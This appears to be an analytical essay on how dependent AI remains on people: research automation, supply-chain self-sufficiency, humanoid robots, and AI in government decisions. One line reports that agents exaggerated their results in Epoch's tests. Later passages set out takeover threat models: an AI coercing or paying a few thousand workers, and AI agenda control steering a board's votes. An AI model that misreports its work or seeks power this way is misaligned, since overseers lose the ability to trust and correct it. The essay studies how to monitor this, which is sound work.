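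Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on somebody else's answer to their own question. However, Epoch AI found the same split between engineering and judgment when it tried to automate its own staff's work.

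These failures are consistent with METR's finding. METR measured people and AI working together on improvements that are easy to specify, whereas Epoch and Kirgis tested AI alone on problems where it had to find a good idea and recognise whether the idea worked. A researcher with hundreds of tireless engineers could easily get twice as much done, even if the engineers could get very little done without the researcher.

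### Applying the removal test

The removal test separates cases where AI alone still produced something from cases where people merely did less.

| Case | What people still did | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Approved purchases, filled fridges, stopped bad deals | People do less; sales would end when the fridges were empty |
| Stockholm café | Made the coffee, caught bad orders | People do less; sales would end at once |
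| DeliverBench | Supplied the projects and set the standards | AI alone produces a result, usually with serious flaws |
| Anthropic's research | Supervised all of it and led most of it | People do less; what AI would achieve alone is unknown |
| Epoch's test | Chose the problem and supplied the computing | AI alone makes some progress, far less than people did |
| Kirgis and colleagues' study | Chose the questions | AI alone produces results that the researchers would not accept |

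The café would probably cope better without Mona than without its baristas. If Andon Labs switched Mona off, the baristas could order the bread themselves, and they probably wouldn't order eggs as Mona did. In the research cases, removing the AI would harm the work.

Epoch's 15% concerns one improvement on a problem that somebody else picked. A laboratory has to keep improving its models month after month, so the result doesn't show that AI research has reached adequacy, the point at which AI alone produces some output. Ajeya Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that AI research is very close to adequacy but has probably not reached it. Cotra expects that large teams of agents replacing every researcher and engineer would get badly stuck, and that progress would stop within weeks. But Cotra takes seriously the counterargument that tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still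 make slow progress over several years.

Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps two years after that. At parity, losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people. Cotra defines full automation more strictly, as the point when the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace.

To test the prediction that agents would get stuck within weeks, a company could leave them alone for three months with its code and a fixed amount of computing power. It would have to judge the outcome by testing the models the agents produced, since Epoch found that agents exaggerate in their reports. The company could also give a second group of agents the same computing power and a few researchers to direct them, then compare the results to see how much the researchers added.

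Such a trial would take a lot of computing power that the company could otherwise use for its real research. It would also remove only the laboratory's own staff, not the people who make its chips and supply its electricity.

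## How many people does it take to keep AI running?

Ajeya Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, from miners to electricians, though she says she does not know the number. That number would have to reach zero before AI could outlast humanity. Cotra thinks it will probably reach zero within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

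### What counts as self-sufficient AI?

In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, plus the machinery that makes and powers them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This definition applies the removal test to the whole world at once.

To pass, AI would first have to repair and eventually replace its own power stations, buildings and chips as they decay. It would also have to multiply. At first it might fit more copies onto existing chips by making its software more efficient, but those gains would run out and it would need more chips. Over longer periods it would have to find new materials and sources of energy, and protect itself against dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

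Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI in 2025. In the version that the news site ChainCatcher quotes, an AI counts as AGI if, given a robot body, it could continue civilization by itself after all humans disappeared. He reserves "superintelligence" for AI so good that people working with it no longer add to productivity, which is close to what Cotra calls supremacy.

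Buterin's definition covers only what AI can do, because AI is given the robots in the thought experiment. Cotra's also requires that enough robots already exist. Suppose AI could run every power station, but electricity companies still employed people to maintain them. This AI might meet Buterin's definition, but if everyone died, the grid could fail before the AI built robots to repair it.

Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to last at most a couple of years in the AI industry, because companies would gain so much from closing it. They could also take over suppliers that were slow to automate. A gap that short seems more likely for AI laboratories and chip designers, which already automate as much of their own work as they can, than for electricity grids, which have strict regulators and many other customers.

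### From the quartz mine to the data centre

An AI chip begins as quartz. Furnaces turn the quartz into silicon, chemical plants purify it, and other factories melt it, grow it into crystals and slice the crystals into wafers. A chip plant then spends months building circuits on each wafer. It needs gases, acids and light-sensitive chemicals from specialised suppliers, and lithography machines that print patterns with light. Other factories package the chips and put them into servers. Ships, planes and lorries carry goods between these stages, and the data centre that houses the servers needs electricity, cooling and repairs for as long as it runs.

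Globaia's *AI Chain*, an online map of this supply chain, shows 109 stages joined by 213 dependencies. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. If AI could run every stage but one, it would still stop growing when its stocks from that stage ran out, unless it found a substitute.

Chip manufacturing is among the most automated stages of the AI supply chain. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, and Lee, in his debate with Cotra, supposes that most of the routine work has already been automated. But machines break down, and people with very specific knowledge have to be there day and night to fix them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, still had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024.

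Building data centres takes much more manual work. In *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, the think tank CSIS points out that nobody can wire, cool or open a data centre without electricians, pipefitters, welders, labourers and technicians who install cooling systems. In early 2025 CSIS named chips, money and electric power as the constraints on AI growth in the United States, and it now adds skilled labour.

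Before robots can replace these workers, somebody has to make the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that producing 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would run them. The American company Agility plans to employ 500 people at a factory with a target of 10,000 robots a year. At that rate, making 10 million robots a year would take 500,000 workers, so the lower estimates assume that larger factories will need far fewer workers per robot. These figures leave out the people who make the robots' motors and gears.

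### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and will more likely than not exist within ten. Lee thinks the chance of it existing within 20 years is less than 10%, and the chance of it never existing is 10% or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robot bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are not good enough either, especially the hands, but he accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

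Lee worries more about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A short working life also limits how many robots can be at work at once:

number of working robots = robots made per year × working life in years

If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted ten years, there would eventually be 100 million at work. If each lasted only a month, there would be about 830,000. Repairs would make robots last longer, but a person or machine would have to do that work too.

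Lee expects that, once a good prototype exists, it will take 10 to 20 years to make the 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots that could replace people. Cotra replies that if production of good enough robots were clearly doubling every year, forecasters should extend the trend, as they can with solar panels and batteries. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably but doesn't agree that reliability improves predictably. Ten years ago, the self-driving car company Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

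Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that manufacturing could go somewhat faster than Lee expects. They consider what would happen if robots became useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If output then doubled every year, factories would have made another 100 million robots by the end of 2033 starting from 10 million a year, or by the middle of 2035 starting from 3 million. That is six to eight years after the surge began. However, it assumes that robots already do most manual work well, which Lee finds hardest to predict.

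Lee's other example is a delivery robot from the company Starship, a box on wheels that carries lunches at four miles an hour. When he saw it at a university six years before the debate, it worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks they needed no major breakthrough, and he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back.

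Cotra expects profitability to be less of an obstacle to automation in chipmaking. Lee doubts that automating a chip plant would be especially profitable, since it would save wages without necessarily producing chips much faster. Cotra responds that AI companies will soon want far more chips than TSMC is preparing to make. A shortage of trained staff makes it hard to build plants elsewhere, so AI that had learned the specialists' unwritten knowledge would be very valuable.

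The incentive is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain, but Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle much of their work. Training on a very broad range of text produced programming, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, so developers did not automate them one by one. She thinks physical skills could follow a similar pattern.

Lee expects people to keep doing the last 1% of many jobs for a long time. A robot bolted to a factory floor is usually cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it can do most of a task if a person brings it a box of parts. The work left to people would also be scattered around the world. If AI depends on a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do what the robots can't.

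Work scattered across many sites can require more people than the same amount of work in one place. Suppose 30 million people keep AI running and machines take over 99% of their work. If the remaining 1% were all in one place, 300,000 people could do it. But if it were spread over 200,000 mines, substations and other sites that each needed someone there day and night, it would take about a million people, because filling one post around the clock takes about five.

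Many of these disagreements come from different views of how much AI itself will speed things up. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI will take over AI research first and that the resulting systems will learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the supply chain would then mainly require building and deploying enough robots. She also thinks very intelligent AI might not need humanoid robots at all, because it might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. His precedents all come from companies run by human engineers, so they are good evidence about ordinary progress but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI takes over research as Cotra predicts.

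### Humanoid robots in 2026

Lee calls humanoid robots "a canary in the coal mine", because they could do the odd jobs that fixed robots leave to people. If production of even mediocre humanoids grew rapidly, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

Production of humanoid robots is rising fast. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports shipments of more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and forecasts over 50,000 for the year. By the end of September, shipments for the year had passed 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The bank Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China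 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one firm's count of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. A different Chinese industry group puts the country's shipments above 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The counts may differ partly because some include robots with arms and a head but wheels instead of legs. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, excludes those from its own total of about 18,000 humanoids built by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*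 (2026).

Most of these robots do not replace workers. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 19% were for serving and guiding the public, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received only about 4,000 humanoids in those six months. Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Denain and Rivière call the current trend "anomalous" because demand for entertainment robots may not predict how many robots will be bought to do people's jobs.

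Both the robots and their prices vary widely. The Chinese company UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services in 2025, or roughly $114,000 per robot. TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？* reports that UBTECH's lifelike U1 starts at 119,800 yuan, about $18,000, but that its launch audience was unimpressed. A small humanoid called Bumi costs less than $1,600, according to Daily Maverick, but its makers designed it to move about and interact with people, not for work.

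There is less information about reliability. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), the manufacturer Agibot reports that its robots in one factory tell good products from faulty ones with 100% success. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took one to two weeks. But the success rate doesn't show how long the robots' joints last or how often someone has to repair them, which Lee would want to know.

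A shortage of parts could also slow production. Each large joint needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière calculate that the reducers made worldwide each year would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other machine used any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Denain and Rivière expect supply to at least quadruple by 2030, and to grow much more if demand surges.

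Cotra would watch some of the same evidence, along with progress in robot hands and the AI that controls them. If general-purpose robot AI stagnated over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency to take longer by this route. Leet and colleagues measured rapid gains in 2026, which suggest it isn't stagnating, though those gains cover only a few months. Cotra would also expect robots to take over more of the work in chip plants and power stations, and would see a lack of progress there as a sign of slow automation.

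By Lee's test, the production figures favour Cotra, but only modestly while so few of the robots do useful work.

### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people a given AI population needs and track that number over time. This would be more informative than asking only whether AI is self-sufficient, because the answer would stay "no" while the number fell from 30 million to 3,000. Cotra expects that even when AI is nearly self-sufficient, there will be a period when people still do a few scattered tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

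The first difficulty is deciding whom to count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the AI development workforce as the people who design, train and deploy AI systems, which leaves out miners and chip plant workers. A much wider count would include the farmers who feed the miners and the teachers who train the engineers. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who estimated that maintaining today's technology takes between 100 million and a billion people. He reasoned that even a speciality of only 500 people must train about 20 new ones a year and needs teachers for them. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* gives an estimate of about 600 million.

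Those estimates are for a society that also supplies its people with homes, schools and holidays, so they are probably too high for a supply chain that serves only AI. AI could also sharply reduce the number of people needed by preserving rare skills, since nobody would have to train a new specialist every time one retired.

It is also unclear how to measure the AI population that these people keep running. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts with an estimate that GPT-5 produces 19 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. Dividing this by the 240,000 tokens that a person might process in a day gives about 80 million digital workers. But Epoch AI warns that a token from GPT-5 may not be worth the same as one from a person. A steadier measure would be the number of people needed to keep a fixed amount of computing power running. A separate count could cover the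 people needed to expand it, since running existing chips takes fewer people than making new ones.

If the number of people needed to keep AI running fell to a few thousand, AI would still depend on people, but a group that small would be easy to bribe or threaten. Cotra worries that an AI trying to seize power could rely on a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors. The table shows the annual cost of paying $1 million to each person the AI needed.

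| People needed | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 30 million | $30 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces |
| 1 million | $1 trillion |
| 10,000 | $10 billion |
| 1,000 | $1 billion |

No company could afford the first of these, but several AI companies could afford the last two. By the same arithmetic, a general strike would not stop a government or a company's owners from keeping AI running against everyone else's wishes if they had a few thousand workers on their side.

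Lee doubts that the number could fall that low while AI still needed people at all. He argues that if a thousand human bodies were enough, AI could replace them with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing the robots. Cotra had in mind a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots, but Lee thinks the scattered last 1% of jobs would still require far more people.

Lee does think that AI could direct a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything. Tens of millions of people would wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as the AI told them, though he hopes that nobody would put up with it. Their bargaining power would depend on how easily others could replace them. The AI could replace a worker who refused if it could talk anyone through the job, but if the job took years of practice, even a thousand specialists could stop the work by refusing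 together. A count of the people AI needs should also record how many others could do the same jobs.

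## Could a government run without people, and how would we know?

A government provides services like a company, but it also makes decisions that bind people, such as laws and court judgments. AI could do nearly all the work behind those decisions without having the authority to make them. Whether a government could run without people therefore depends on its laws as well as on AI's abilities. It also depends on how much rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and officials to cooperate.

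The work of government divides roughly into routine administration, forecasting and advice, adjudication, negotiation and deliberation, enforcement, and making authoritative decisions. AI now roughly matches leading forecasters on short-term questions. There is much less evidence about the other kinds of work, and nobody has built a good test for some of them.

### Routine administration

Software already does much of this work. The IRS, for example, processed slightly more tax returns with about a quarter fewer staff. Some governments now want AI to handle whole services. *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes an "agent-based state" in which AI takes over routine tasks and citizens get help through a chat service called Diia.AI. This is the ministry's own account, and it does not compare the AI with the staff who did the work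 before.

Trials in other countries are more informative but older. In early 2024 Australia's financial regulator commissioned a blind comparison in which its staff and an AI model, Llama 2, summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors gave the staff's summaries 81% of the available points and the AI's 47%. Llama 2 was much weaker than today's models, so the trial is mainly useful as an example of how to run such a test.

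Later that year, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no firm evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Both British studies measured how much AI helps staff, so they don't show what would happen without staff. A better test would give AI a typical month of an office's cases, including those that ordinary software cannot finish, and compare its decisions with those of experienced officials.

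### Forecasting and advice

Governments need forecasts of things like inflation, migration and wars, and forecasts are easier to score than most official work. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that the superforecasters were still modestly ahead. The best model tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.101. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

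The gap had more or less closed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These often require judgment about one-off events, whereas the test's other questions come from regular data such as economic statistics.

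In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. The institute extrapolates from those results to newer questions, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objects that the questions are unlike those its clients ask, and that AI may just be copying the markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

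Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the first problem because people and AI forecast the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of leading AI "bots" scored against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
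|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are those given to the outcome that happened. If the professionals gave that outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

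The professionals' lead in both 2026 tournaments could have been due to chance, but that does not prove the two sides are equal. In the spring results, which Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the uncertainty range ran from a 4.9-point deficit for the bots to a 2.4-point lead. People still filled the top four places in the summer's individual rankings. But the professionals had advantages that Good Judgment says the superforecasters lacked. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half.

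The concern about copying matters more for a government without people. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions about as well as the market did, but relied heavily on market prices. If people stopped trading, such a system would lose one of its best sources of information. *AIA Forecaster* found that its AI system did worse than the market on a difficult set of questions, but that combining the two forecasts beat the market alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that market prices did not, and vice versa.

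Advice requires conditional forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A minister considering a tax cut wants to know what will happen if the government cuts the tax and what will happen if it does not. Only one of those forecasts can ever be checked against an outcome. A conditional forecast can also be accurate but misleading. If governments tend to cut taxes when a recession is coming, a forecast that unemployment will rise after a cut may be correct even though the cut does not cause the rise.

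### Judging cases and settling disagreements

Experiments suggest that AI can follow legal rules more consistently than human judges do. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. That experiment had varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. A second study used a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

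It is debatable whether this makes GPT-5 the better judge. Consistency is an improvement if sympathy sways judges towards people who resemble them, but a judge may also bend a rule because applying it would be cruel. Both experiments supplied a finished case file, so neither tested whether AI could question a lying witness or decide which facts to investigate. No good benchmark tracks AI's judgments in real disputes through to appeal, or measures whether the losing side accepts them.

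Google DeepMind tested AI as a mediator in an experiment published in 2024. Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on political questions, and the AI and a human mediator each tried to write a statement that the whole group could endorse. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. However, the human mediator was another participant, so the result doesn't show that AI mediates better than a professional. The groups also had nothing to lose by agreeing, while politicians may have to give up money or power to carry out an agreement.

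The closest thing to a benchmark for negotiation is the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances. In 2022 Meta's AI Cicero played 40 games of it online and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. But the rules of Diplomacy set each player's goal. A trade negotiator has to find out what their own government and its voters would accept, which may change during the talks, and there is no good benchmark for doing this.

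### Enforcement

Enforcement includes arresting suspects, inspecting factories, seizing property and fighting wars. It combines physical work with decisions about when to use force. No good benchmark compares AI with police officers or soldiers across the whole job. A test would also need to count restraint as a success, such as when an officer calms someone down and avoids an arrest.

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that policymakers have paid these systems little attention because they assume a person still makes the judgment. In practice, the systems produce recommendations faster than people can check them and largely determine which options an officer sees. An officer can choose one of three suggested targets without having had any part in deciding which others to leave out.

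### Albania's AI minister

A forecast is equally useful whoever makes it, but only someone with legal authority can award a government contract. Albania seemed to challenge this requirement in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would be a cabinet minister. He promised it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

Diella began as a virtual assistant on the government's website. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the presidential decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella as a minister, but made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires cabinet members to be natural persons. When journalists asked the president whether the appointment broke the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial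 post, according to Newsday (2025). A month after the announcement, DW found that Diella was still giving simple answers on the website, and found no evidence that it made government decisions.

The government does plan to use AI in procurement. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) lists four jobs for Diella: to help draft the terms of a tender, specify who is eligible to bid, set price limits and check that bidders' documents are complete. A human expert would review its recommendations at every stage.

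Albania has been slow to bring AI into public procurement. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, Brojka (2026) understood that the state's information technology agency would buy a separate system for procurement, and described the announcements about Diella as political communication bordering on public relations. The agency had not answered Brojka's questions. More recently, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that the government was ready to start building a new procurement system and that Diella was "being prepared" for a role in it. According to the same page, humans will still make the decisions. In another official statement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

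As far as the public record shows, Diella makes no decisions that would otherwise need a minister. Officials write the tenders, choose the winners and sign the contracts, and Rama is accountable for Diella.

Even if AI did choose the winners of tenders, corruption could move to whoever builds and maintains the system. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. Brojka adds that an AI trained on past tenders could learn to favour the firms that won corruptly.

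Albania's 2024 amendment to its procurement law got less publicity but may matter more. It allows AI at several stages, and Brojka lists automatically freezing and unfreezing tenders when somebody complains as one use. Freezing a tender is a small decision, but it has legal force. Legislators can hand over authority in small steps like this without anyone having to decide whether a machine can be a minister.

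### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure such changes in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, from the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

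Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways in which people can lose influence:

- **Human disenfranchisement.** Fewer people take part in decisions because AI has replaced them.
- **AI enfranchisement.** AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, for example by becoming voting members.
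- **AI agenda control.** People still make the choice, but AI determines which options reach them.

On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If AI replaces two members and the board shrinks to three people, any two can decide, which leaves three minimal coalitions.

If two AI systems take those seats instead, there are again ten minimal coalitions of three. Only one is entirely human, six contain one AI, and three contain both AIs and one person. The AIs cannot win a vote by themselves, but if they run on the same model and always vote alike, they decide every question on which the three people disagree. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, the people disagree 75% of the time.

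Now suppose that all five members are people, but AI arranges the votes. The board has to choose a site for a hospital, and its members rank the options as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | North | Centre | South |
| Two | Centre | South | North |
| One | South | North | Centre |

A majority prefers North to Centre, a majority prefers Centre to South, and a majority prefers South to North. If the board votes between two sites and then between the winner and the third, the site left out of the first vote always wins. For example, Centre beats South in the first vote and then loses to North. The AI can therefore get any of the three sites chosen without changing anyone's mind, as long as members vote for the site they prefer each time.

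Agenda control is even simpler if the AI can leave a site off the list. A site then needs the AI to list it as well as three votes.

| Board | Minimal coalitions | Size | Entirely human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two AIs | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five people, with an AI choosing the options (counting only voters) | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| The same board, counting the AI as a gatekeeper | 10 | 4 | 0 |
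| One AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We cannot distinguish the fourth board from the first by counting voters. The size of the minimal coalitions is also unreliable by itself, because it falls when people lose their seats but rises when an AI gains a veto.

The model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, as in the last row. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close institutions are to this point, where the loss of human influence could become irreversible. But the definition describes how concentrated power is, not whether AI holds it. A human dictator fits it, and so does a board of five people that must act unanimously, because its only decisive coalition is the whole board. To show that people have lost control, the metric would need to record who belongs to the final coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

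### People who vote as the AI suggests

People can have much less influence over decisions than their seats on a board suggest. Suppose each member of a five-person board follows an AI's recommendation on 90% of yes-or-no questions and independently votes against it on the rest. The board rejects the recommendation only when at least three members vote against it, which happens less than 1% of the time. Every member could truthfully report often disagreeing with the AI, even though the board almost never overrules it. Members who talked to each other might overrule it more often, because one person who noticed a mistake could persuade the others.

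Albania may soon provide a real example. McCarthy Tétrault reports that the government plans to give an AI assistant to each of the ruling party's 83 members of parliament by the end of 2026. The assistants would record sessions, summarise what members missed and suggest how to respond in debates. Those 83 members are a majority of the 140-seat parliament, so they form an all-human decisive coalition. If they all relied on similar summaries from the same system, the system could influence what the whole majority knew about a bill. Moon and Boudreaux suggest considering a rule for high-stakes decisions that every decisive coalition must contain a minimum number of people, but such a rule would not detect this influence.

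Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests also tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that people are deferring more or that the AI has improved, and tests with planted mistakes can help to tell which. To measure influence more directly, researchers could give the same file to many similar committees and randomly vary which option the AI recommends. If most committees choose whatever the AI recommended, its advice is determining the outcome.

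Agenda control needs a different test, because people cannot object when an AI leaves out an option they have never heard of. Boudreaux writes down some ideas before consulting an AI, for fear of accepting whatever it offers. A committee could do the same and then check which of its members' ideas were missing from the AI's list. This would reveal options the AI had left out, but not those that neither the committee nor the AI had thought of.

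Coalitions are also much harder to observe in a state than on a board. Cabinets usually meet in private, and a prime minister may settle a question with one colleague before the others discuss it. Party leaders can tell members how to vote. Different decisions need different people. A budget may need a majority in parliament, while a court can block a deportation by itself. Researchers could start with agencies that keep written records of who proposed, changed and approved each decision. Those records would still omit private conversations, where the decision may have been made.

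Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the loss of control: AI systems would have to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. These reasons are plausible, but they do not follow from the number of coalitions. Many countries have escaped rule by one person, partly because even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders.

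### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where opponents of the coup had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Those officers would not have appeared on any list of the Soviet leadership's decision-makers, but their refusal mattered because the plotters had nobody else willing and able to storm the building.

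In their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. They also warn that it could use AI to influence citizens' culture and behaviour in ways that made it harder for them to organise. Norway's history suggests that this loss of incentive is not automatic, since the country became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and like other oil states it still needs its citizens as soldiers and officials.

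Governments still depend heavily on people's work for revenue. In 2024, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and corporate income taxes only about a tenth. A shift from individual income and payroll taxes to corporate taxes would be an early sign of change, but it could mislead because most company profits also depend on employees at present. A government that taxed only companies would still lose most of its revenue if everyone stopped working. The revenue that would remain is a more informative measure. It would come from firms that could keep operating without staff or human customers, and today it is probably close to zero.

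If a few AI companies eventually paid most of the taxes, the government would still need people, but far fewer of them. It would depend on the companies' owners instead of on millions of workers, and those owners could threaten to move abroad or stop paying, as workers can now threaten to strike.

A government's dependence on soldiers and police is best measured by how many people would have to obey before it could use force against its own citizens. The total number of troops is a poor substitute, because an army could keep all its soldiers but buy enough autonomous drones that it no longer needed most of them to obey. It could also replace pilots with drones but still need mechanics, who could ground the whole fleet by refusing to work. An estimate should include everyone who operates, repairs and supplies the weapons, and how quickly the government could replace those who refused.

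Even a very small number of officials can have leverage. On 25 January 2019, during a US government shutdown in which many federal employees had worked without pay for a month, about ten air traffic controllers did not come to work. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time, and President Trump agreed to reopen the government that afternoon. Other pressures had been building for weeks, so the controllers may not have caused the decision. But about ten people in a federal workforce of more than two million had disrupted air travel in the country's largest city, because nobody could quickly replace them.

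For the same reason, a fall in the number of officials doesn't show that a government needs them less. The IRS forced employees to transfer to its telephone lines, which suggests that each remaining employee may have become harder to replace.

| People rulers need | Figure that would show dependence falling | Easier figure that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Revenue that would remain if people stopped working | Share of revenue from company taxes |
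| Soldiers and police | Fewest people whose refusal would stop an order to use force | Number of troops |
| Officials | Share of services that would still work after a month without staff | Number of employees or AI projects |

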